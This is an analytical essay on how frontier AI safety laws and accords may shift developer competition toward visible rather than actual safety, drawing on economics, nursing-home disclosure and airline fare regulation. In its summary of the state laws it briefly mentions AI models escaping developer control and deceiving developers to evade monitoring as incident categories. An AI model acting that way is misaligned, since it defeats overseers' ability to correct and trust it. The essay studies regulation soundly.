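# How safety regulation may shift competition among frontier AI developers toward the appearance of safety

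## What AI safety rules require of frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The best-known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compete on their models' capabilities, price and speed of release, and on how far customers, employees and governments trust them with a technology that may do serious harm. For years each company decided largely for itself how much to spend on preventing that harm and how much to tell outsiders about it. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now regulate some of those choices, and in September 2026 the White House obtained promises from six companies on some of the same matters.

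Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's precautions from two documents, the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework is a published statement of how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In it, the company typically names a few dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, sets the level of capability at which it will treat each danger as real, and lists what it will do at that point. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. Both documents were voluntary at first, and a company that published them could contrast itself with rivals that did not.

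That advantage is disappearing. If every large developer must publish a safety framework, what developers can still compete on depends on what the rules require, which companies they cover, and how binding they are.

### Who must comply, and since when

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, available in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a "large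 frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish some basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks these rules faces no fine under it. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to impose them.

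Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then the legislature had amended the act to cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also replaced New York's own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a dedicated office, which California lacks, inside its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, and the large developers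 pay its running costs.

The third law is Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires a yearly audit by an independent outside party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as its one large difference from the other two laws. Its fines match New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

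All three states define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Everyday harms such as bad medical advice or discrimination fall outside these laws. Because developers are unlikely to build separate models for different states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard.

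The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and places its heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

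The Act gives little detail on how developers should meet these duties. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Signing it is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead,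 project optimism and police yourselves." After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). In the same statement, the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these commitments.

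Some federal rules may not be public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the leading companies met with the government at the White House in August to discuss the regulation of frontier models. A rulebook that only some companies have seen is hard to compare with published rules.

### Plans, disclosures, incidents and outsiders

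These regimes differ in date and wording, but they draw on four kinds of duty: to write a plan and follow it, to disclose information, to report incidents, and to give outsiders access.

The state laws centre on a safety plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies beyond them, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its models inside the company. The Californian text requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them, and the new office could make that small change of verb matter in practice. Each developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may also strengthen or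 weaken the framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code writes a similar document but sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that would help others assess or reduce the risk. The Code is also more specific about content, naming four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The accord's equivalent of a plan is the set of internal controls due in January. Their stated purpose is to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

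In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part, no later than the day a new frontier model becomes available. A system card containing this information is enough, so the law largely adopts a format the industry had already invented. In its findings, the legislature credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. In all three states, developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

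A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the use of its models inside the company. The public has no right to see these summaries, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer picks the alternative schedule and notifies the Office of Emergency Services; in New York and Illinois, the state must agree to it.

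A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because three of its four categories require that harm has already occurred: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to injury or death, loss of control that leads to injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer therefore need not tell the state about a near miss that hurts nobody and involves no deception. Incident reports are confidential, though each state will publish an anonymised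 yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The European Code sets its deadlines by the type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious damage to health.

The regimes differ most in how they provide for outside scrutiny. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to third-party assessment and report how far third parties were involved. It does not require the developer to use third parties, but a developer that used none would have to disclose that. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they take their concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Illinois has the same protections. New York's final text has no equivalent protections and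 does not require an audit. An earlier version did require one, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, blames the requirement's removal on months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

The Illinois audit is the most demanding of these provisions in the United States, but it does not cover the quality of the developer's framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving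 it. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and determines whether it has "substantially complied" with its statutory duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore, in principle, give a clean report to a company that fully carries out a weak framework.

European rules provide for outside evaluation in two ways. Signatories of the Code must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, demand the access it needs to do so, and in serious cases require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. No American state has given an official that last power. The accord's external auditor is due by the end of December 2026, a year before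 the first audit duty in Illinois begins, but the White House statement contains no standard for the auditor to apply.

### Management-based regulation

Nearly all of this is what scholars call management-based regulation, which requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan but does not prescribe the measures in it. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, is the standard treatment of the idea. It sorts rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology rule applies while the company acts and requires a particular device, such as a filter on a chimney. A performance rule applies to the result, limiting what may come out of the chimney but letting the factory choose how to meet the limit. A management rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the factory to study its own hazards, decide what to do about them, and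 then do it.

A technology rule for AI might require every developer to keep model weights on machines without an internet connection. A performance rule might forbid the release of any model that lets more than a set share of untrained testers work out how to make a pathogen. SB 53 contains neither kind of rule. It requires developers to describe their cybersecurity practices and define their own thresholds.

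Legislators had reasons to choose management rules. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules suit industries whose companies differ a good deal from one another and whose results a regulator cannot easily measure. The second condition clearly holds here, since legislators want to prevent catastrophes, and it is hard to measure catastrophes that do not happen. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, add that a government that legislates early may lock in measures that turn out not to work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. The companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check what the companies tell them. Federal officials have preferred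 even less regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the accord.

The checking half of the bargain is the less developed one. Singer and Ziosi's group, which is sympathetic to the law, concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (Its members are close to the subject: one now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

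The strictness of a management rule also varies by company, which matters for competition. The law sets a common minimum for having a plan but a much looser one for what the plan contains. For example, one developer might promise in its framework to hold back any model that passes a certain danger test until outside experts have examined it, while another promises only to take the test result into account. If both then release such a model immediately, only the first has broken its framework and can be fined.

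Even so, this approach to regulation is spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the three state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Meanwhile, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### What the rules leave open

A dimension of competition is anything on which rivals try to outdo each other. The table shows which of the main dimensions each regime fixes.

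| Rules | What they fix | Capability and price | Speed of release | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2026) | Published framework; report with each release; incident reports in 15 days | Open | Open once the report is out | Covered by the plan and by confidential summaries; no set limits |
| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | As California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Open | As California | As California |
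| Illinois, SB 315 (2027; framework and audit 2028) | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Open | As California | As California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Framework and model report for the regulator; incident reports; outside testing, with exceptions | Open, unless the Commission restricts a model | Open; no approval needed in advance | Partly covered, through duties during development |
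| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, monitoring team, auditor, board review | Open | Open | Partly covered, through controls on models' access to systems |

No regime caps how capable a model may become or regulates its price. A developer must finish its paperwork by the day of release, which takes some staff time, but it needs no official approval and faces no waiting period. The rules are least clear-cut for use inside the company. The state laws require a developer to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them confidentially. But they do not count internal use as deployment, so a company can use a new model for its own research for months before the public report is due.

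A developer that wants to get ahead of its rivals under these rules can compete in five areas. The most obvious is whatever the rules leave open, such as building a more capable or cheaper model, releasing it earlier, or making heavier use of unreleased models in the company's own laboratories. The second is any input or score that regulators, auditors or customers come to reward, such as the size of a safety team or the result of a well-known test. The third is thresholds and definitions, because much depends on whether a model counts as "substantially modified", whether a capability has crossed a line that the company drew, and whether an event was a critical safety incident. The fourth is paperwork, where companies may compete to produce the most thorough-looking framework or the longest system card. The fifth is what a company tells customers, recruits, investors and politicians about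 how safe it is, in advertisements and speeches as well as in legally required documents.

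## Why rivalry moves when a rule fixes one dimension

A company that can no longer outdo its rivals in one way still wants their customers, so it competes in other ways. Stigler (1968), in *Price and Non-Price Competition*, analysed this for prices fixed by a government or a cartel. Companies that are barred from undercutting one another spend on other ways to attract customers until the extra profit from the fixed price is gone.

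Imagine a rule that sets the price of a hotel room at $100 when the room costs $70 to provide. Every additional guest is worth $30, so a hotel gains by spending anything less than $30 to attract one, perhaps on better breakfasts. Its neighbours lose guests and improve their own breakfasts. The spending stops when another guest costs as much to attract as the guest brings in. It can stop sooner, with some profit left, if further improvements no longer attract anyone. (Economists later applied the same reasoning to airlines, which competed on service while the government set their fares.)

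The hotels' breakfasts are an example of displaced rivalry, meaning competitive effort that moves to other dimensions after a rule fixes one. If an improvement costs $30 a guest and guests value it at $35, it is useful. If they value it at $10, the hotels waste $20 a guest, and most guests would rather have had a cheaper room. If the hotels instead spend the $30 on advertisements that only move guests from one hotel to another, the rivalry is for show, because it changes what people believe about the rooms but not the rooms themselves.

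Stigler's argument only partly fits AI safety rules. A fixed price above cost creates a profit for rivals to compete for, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework creates a cost. The duty is also a minimum, which any developer may exceed. So there is good reason to expect developers to keep competing once they all have frameworks, but predicting what they will compete on requires knowing what outsiders reward.

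### Rewards for what outsiders can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Because attention is limited, a larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when the critics are right. In their model the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

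B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The employer scales the bonus down further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

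If the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for attention, the ratio is positive and the best bonus shrinks. It can fall below zero, and then the employer does better with no bonus, however accurate the measure. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than the measured task alone would justify.

An extreme case shows how strong the crowding out can be. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail, and a house built without that attention is worth nothing. The builder doesn't mind working a certain number of hours and finds every task equally tiring. Even a tiny bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all those hours into speed. With a flat fee, the builder has no reason to prefer one task to another and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks, so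 the best bonus is zero. Few real tasks are such perfect substitutes, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The direction of this shift has some experimental support. In a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered a bonus for each piece produced (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). The workers produced more pieces, but quality fell.

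Customers, investors, regulators and recruits all reward a frontier developer, much as employers reward a worker. They can count the pages of its system card and compare its test scores, but they can hardly measure its actual safety, meaning how unlikely its models are to cause serious harm. The comparison with a worker is limited because no regulator can abolish the market's reward for a more capable model the way an employer can abolish a bonus.

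A regulator could weaken that reward, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. Employers often use the second method when they cannot measure performance, for instance by forbidding staff to do private business in office hours. A compulsory wait before each release, which no current regime imposes, would similarly restrain AI developers by reducing the gain from rushing.

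### A developer with 100 units of effort

A small invented example shows how a well-meant rule can reduce actual safety. A developer has 100 units of effort, made up of staff time, computing time and managers' attention. It divides them among capability, actual safety and visible safety, meaning the signs of safety that outsiders can see. It chooses the division that maximizes

6√(capability) + 3√(visible safety) + 1√(actual safety)

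The weights 6, 3 and 1 stand for how strongly outsiders reward each kind of effort. Actual safety has a low weight because outsiders can't see it. The square roots mean that the first units of each kind of effort achieve more than later ones.

The developer divides its effort best when one more unit would bring the same gain on every dimension. Otherwise, it could do better by moving effort to the dimension with the larger gain. A unit added to a dimension with weight w and effort e brings a gain of about w / (2√e). For these gains to be equal, √e must be proportional to w, so e must be proportional to w². The squares of the weights are 36, 9 and 1, so the developer spends about 78 units on capability, 20 on visible safety and 2 on actual safety.

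Now a rule requires 40 units of visible safety. The remaining 60 units go to capability and actual safety in the ratio 36 to 1, or about 58.4 and 1.6 units. The developer now looks twice as safe, but its effort on actual safety has fallen by a quarter.

| Situation | Capability | Visible safety | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.3 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Rule demands 40 units of visible safety | 58.4 | 40 | 1.6 |
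| Same rule, and inspection raises the weight on actual safety to 3 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Inspection without the rule | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| No rule or inspection, but the weight on capability falls to 3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 5.3 |

Inspection affects actual safety far more than the rule does. If inspectors can tell how safe the models really are, and the weight on actual safety rises to 3, the developer puts 48 of its 60 free units into capability and 12 into actual safety. Inspection without the rule would raise actual safety further, to 16.7, because the rule ties up effort in visible safety, some of which would otherwise go to actual safety. Halving the reward for capability also more than doubles actual safety, although most of the effort this frees goes into visible safety.

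The weights are made up, and so are the sizes of these changes. But actual safety falls under the rule with any weights, as long as returns diminish, the budget is fixed, the three kinds of work are separate, and the rule demands more visible safety than the developer would have chosen.

### When the rule raises actual safety

In practice the three kinds of work overlap. An engineer who has to write down how the company protects its model weights may find weaknesses in that protection. In the example, the rule adds about 20.4 units of visible work and removes about 0.55 units of actual safety. If every 100 units of visible work also produced just 2.7 units of actual safety, the loss would disappear. The required by-product roughly doubles, to 5.4 units, if the developer counts on it and cuts its other safety work accordingly.

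Those hurdles are low because this developer was doing so little for actual safety. For a developer that already gives actual safety a weight of 3, the hurdle is 20 units per 100. Paperwork that would improve a careless company can therefore distract a careful one from actual safety.

The result also changes if the developer raises its total effort from 100 to a little over 120, because it can then comply without cutting anything. The largest AI companies can afford more compliance staff. They may find it harder to add experienced safety researchers, and if those researchers write the documents, the relevant budget is their time, which is close to fixed.

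If buyers can observe quality, they can take the place of inspectors. In the example, they would need to raise the weight they put on actual safety only from 1 to about 1.2 to offset the rule. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), which makes the best-known argument that a legal minimum can raise quality across a whole market, also assumes that buyers can observe quality.

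Ronnen considered two firms that choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Similar products would lead to a price war, so one firm chooses high quality and the other low. A legal minimum then forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm also improves to restore part of the gap, but the gap still narrows and the firms compete harder on price.

In a simple version of the model, the cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality, each extra copy costs nothing, and buyers vary evenly in how much they care about quality. Without a legal minimum, if the better firm's quality is 100, the weaker firm's is 19. If the minimum is set at 32, the better firm raises its quality to about 103, although it already exceeded the minimum. Its price falls by about a tenth and its profit by more than a fifth, while the share of potential buyers who buy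 from either firm rises from 79 to 81 per cent.

Ronnen's standard applies to quality itself, which buyers can see. California's SB 53 sets minimum requirements for documents, and most buyers of AI models cannot judge the risk of a catastrophe that would mainly harm other people. His result therefore supports a performance rule, such as a test of resistance to theft that every developer must pass, more than it supports a duty to publish a plan.

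### Nursing homes after their scores became public

American nursing homes are a good test of these ideas because families find it hard to judge care before they choose a home, and often afterwards too. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing quality scores for each home in six states, and that November it extended the policy to the whole country. The scores included the share of residents who spent most of their time in a bed or chair. Inspectors continued to check homes on about 190 points, many of which the scores left out, such as residents' dignity, housekeeping and record-keeping.

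*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes improved on the published dimensions of quality and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand became more sensitive to the published scores, and there was no sign that homes had cut staff or other inputs. Lu concluded that homes had shifted effort between dimensions without necessarily raising overall quality.

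A companion paper by Lu, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, examines the first months of the policy using 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, some before the scores were published and some after. Lu compared the change in the six pilot states with the change in states that had no published scores yet, which removes national trends from the estimate.

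In for-profit homes, publication reduced the share of residents who had lost control of their bowels or bladder by 1.04 percentage points. The share confined to a bed or chair fell by about as much, though that estimate is less certain. Three other published measures showed no clear change. However, inspectors issued 1.24 more citations for poor quality per visit, against an average of 6.7. Most of the increase, 1.03 citations, was for unpublished aspects of residents' quality of life and the home's administration. Citations for unpublished aspects of care itself hardly changed. Lu tentatively suggests that work on the published measures also improved some of these aspects of care, which made up for the staff time they lost. Nonprofit homes responded in much the same way.

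The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Before any statistical adjustment, citations per visit in for-profit homes rose from 6.84 to 6.98 in the pilot states and fell from 7.23 to 6.96 elsewhere. The gap between those two changes is 0.41, about a third of the adjusted estimate. Lu also warns against concluding that residents were worse off overall, since the published dimensions may be the ones that matter most to their health.

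*Does Information Matter?*, which used the same staggered introduction of the scores with data from 1999 to 2005, found more mixed results. Publishing the scores was generally unrelated to quality or demand, but homes with more competitors improved more than those with few. Competition for visible scores can evidently produce some real improvement, although Lu's inspection data suggest that part of it came at the expense of something else.

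For some homes, underreporting harm was an easier way to look good than improving care. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, studied 13,179 homes and found widespread underreporting of serious falls and pressure ulcers to the official comparison website. But *Inside the Black Box of Improving on Nursing Home Quality Measures* (2021), which drew on interviews with 110 staff members and observation of 12 homes, concluded that most homes were trying to improve care as well as their scores. Staff have an obvious reason to describe their work that way, but the observations make the finding harder to dismiss. The two findings can both be true, since a home can work hard to prevent falls and still fail to report some of them.

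Better ratings changed how both families and homes behaved. The agency introduced a five-star system in 2008 that relies heavily on inspectors' citations, so the published ratings reflected many of the neglected points. Lu (2023) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* that research since then, including Lu's own, shows that disclosure influences demand and motivates homes to improve care. Cheng (2025) found in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers* that residents in California became more responsive to quality after the stars appeared, and that homes reacted both by investing in quality and by admitting patients more selectively. Choosing healthier patients improves a home's record without improving its care.

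Inspection can raise actual quality too, but its timing matters. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that nursing homes worked harder as an inspection approached and relaxed afterwards, because the visits were unannounced but fairly regular. Patients' survival rose and fell with this effort, so the improvement was real while it lasted. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) also found a strong response to inspection that almost entirely disappeared once the inspection ended. The ratings still helped distinguish better homes from worse ones. A regulator who examines an AI developer on a known date each year may therefore learn how it ranks against its rivals but overestimate how careful it is in other months.

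Rules about inputs can also backfire. Several states limited mandatory overtime for nurses to prevent exhaustion, but left nursing homes free to adjust the rest of their staffing. According to Lu's testimony, the homes replaced the lost hours with contract nurses and hired fewer full-time ones, and the quality of care then declined.

### What to expect from companies under a rule

Displaced rivalry is most likely to be useful when the people who reward a company can see the result they want, or when the work that impresses them also produces it. It tends to be wasteful when the reward depends on an input, such as money spent or staff hired, because the company then gains by supplying more of the input than the result requires. It is for show when the company can produce the sign more cheaply than the thing, and nobody checks. (Economists who study signaling add that a sign is informative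 only if a careless company finds it more expensive to give than a careful one does.)

This reasoning leads to several predictions, any of which the history of other industries or the conduct of AI developers could contradict:

- Where a government fixes the price above cost, companies should spend more on service and advertising, and their extra profit should shrink. Lasting high profits with little such spending would be evidence against this.
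- Where a regulator rewards an input or a score, companies should supply more of it than safety requires, except where the same work makes the product safer.
- Where a company decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, close cases should tend to fall on the side with fewer duties.
- Where nobody compares a company's documents with its practice, the documents should improve faster than the practice. If both improve together without any checking, the by-product of paperwork is larger than sceptics suppose.
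- Where customers and investors cannot test claims about safety, careful and careless companies should make much the same claims.
- Where outsiders can observe accidents or inspect at unpredictable times, and can make a poor record expensive, competition should do actual safety little harm and may improve it.

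## Fixed prices for airlines and banks

For decades, federal agencies controlled the prices that American airlines and banks could set. If Stigler was right, they should have competed on service until the extra profit from those prices was gone. Airlines came close to doing that, and banks did much the same until their customers moved their money elsewhere.

### Airline fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board

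From 1938 to 1978, airlines that flew between American states needed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to approve their routes and fares. Airlines on the same route therefore charged essentially the same price. The Board admitted no new national airline in that time, although air traffic grew by about 15 per cent a year, according to *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013). It also distrusted discounts. An airline with older, slower planes could not charge less than a rival with new ones, even if it argued that it would otherwise lose its passengers.

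The Board had much less control over service, and the law did not allow it to limit the number of flights on a route. Jordan (1975) pointed out in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that the Board also let two or more airlines serve most major routes without giving each a fixed share of the passengers. An airline that wanted a larger share could not cut its fare, but it could add a flight, buy a faster plane or serve a better dinner.

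With fares fixed, airlines competed on legroom, food, entertainment and flight attendants' uniforms, and American Airlines put a piano bar in the coach section of its Boeing 747s. They also competed by buying new planes and adding flights, which cost far more. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976), Levine, a lawyer who had worked for the Civil Aeronautics Board, gave the example of the DC-7, which cost 10 to 20 per cent more to run than its predecessor but could cross the country without stopping. He thought that such a plane could not have existed if airlines had been free to compete on price.

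### Why the planes flew half empty

*The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation* (Douglas and Miller, 1974) describes a general inquiry into fares that the Board held in the early 1970s. The two economists testified there for the Department of Transportation. Their model of the industry explains the point at which airlines stop competing by adding flights.

In the model, passengers care about the fare and about convenience, which means a departure close to the time they want and a good chance of a free seat on it. More flights improve both. A flight costs nearly the same to operate whether it is full or empty, so the fare determines what share of the seats an airline must sell to cover its costs. Airlines call the share of seats sold the load factor, and its break-even level is

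cost of a flight / (fare × number of seats)

As long as planes are fuller than the break-even level, airlines add flights to win profit from one another, and the load factor falls towards that level.

Suppose a flight costs $3,000 to run, the plane has 100 seats and the Board sets the fare at $60. The break-even load factor is then 50 per cent. Two airlines serve the route with four flights a day each, and 600 people travel every day whatever the schedule. Each flight carries 75 passengers, and each airline makes $6,000 a day after costs.

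Whether an airline gains from a fifth flight depends on how many passengers it takes from its rival. Several studies from the 1970s found that the airline with most of the capacity on a route attracted more than a proportional share of the passengers. If passengers divide in proportion to the square of each airline's number of flights, an airline with five flights against four gets 61 per cent of them. Its profit rises to about $6,950, while its rival's falls to about $2,050. The rival adds a fifth flight too, and both make $3,000. One airline then adds a sixth flight to make slightly more profit, and the other has to follow. With six flights each, half the seats are empty and neither airline makes a profit. A seventh flight would lose money, but so would going back to five while the other airline stays at six.

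This result depends heavily on the airline with more flights attracting a more than proportional share of passengers. If passengers divided in proportion to flights, neither airline would gain from adding a fifth flight, and it would take more competitors to use up the profit. On real routes, load factors fell as the number of airlines rose.

The next table shows the same route at other fares, once competition has used up the profit.

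| Fare | Passengers needed per flight | Load factor | Flights a day for 600 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 75 | 75% | 8 |
| $50 | 60 | 60% | 10 |
| $60 | 50 | 50% | 12 |
| $75 | 40 | 40% | 15 |

If airlines make no profit at a fare of $60, a regulator may raise the fare to $75. The airlines then add flights until their planes are only 40 per cent full. This brings their profits back to zero, and their higher costs seem to justify another increase. This became known as the ratchet effect. Borenstein and Rose report that it followed the Board's attempts to raise profits through higher fares. By the early 1970s, airlines were filling fewer than half their seats for the first time since the Board began to regulate them.

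The Board tried two remedies. In 1971 it let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on some of the main coast-to-coast routes. These capacity agreements spread to other routes during the fuel shortage of 1973, and the Board ended them in 1975. They directly addressed the trap in the example, because two airlines that both promise to stay at four flights keep their $6,000 a day. But passengers then pay the same $60 for fuller planes and fewer flights, and the airlines keep the savings. In the title of a 1973 article, Jordan described the agreements as "Correcting a Regulatory Imperfection", meaning the Board's lack of control over service.

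The other remedy came out of the fare inquiry. The Board began to calculate fares as if airlines sold 55 per cent of their seats, regardless of how many they actually sold. An airline that filled fewer seats could no longer pass the cost on to passengers through the next fare increase. Douglas and Miller thought this change might be "enlightened" but doubted that it would last.

### California's cheaper flights

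The Board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state, and California was large enough to have busy internal routes. In the mid-1960s, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco on a modern turboprop. The cheapest fare between Boston and Washington, a route 59 miles longer, was $24.65 on the same kind of plane. Levine found that by January 1976 a Californian could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $22.50, while someone who bought the ticket outside the state paid the Board's fare of $44.

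California's airlines could afford this largely because they filled their planes. From 1954 to 1965 they sold 71.2 per cent of their seats, against 59.1 per cent in the coach sections of the big national airlines, according to Jordan. They also usually fitted 5 to 10 per cent more seats into the same type of plane and kept old planes in service for longer. To address the objection that busy routes are easier to fill, Jordan compared the two groups' schedules on the same three Californian routes and found that the local airlines matched their flights more closely to changes in demand.

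Besides service rivalry, Jordan gave two other explanations for the national airlines' high costs. The airlines had to run large, complicated networks, while Pacific Southwest served no more than five airports before 1965 and produced about twice as many seat-miles per employee. They also had less reason to resist high wages and supply prices, because newcomers could not undercut them. Wages made up about 46 per cent of the national airlines' operating costs in 1973, compared with 26 per cent of Air California's in 1974. Borenstein and Rose consider the evidence that workers captured part of the profits less clear than the evidence on empty seats.

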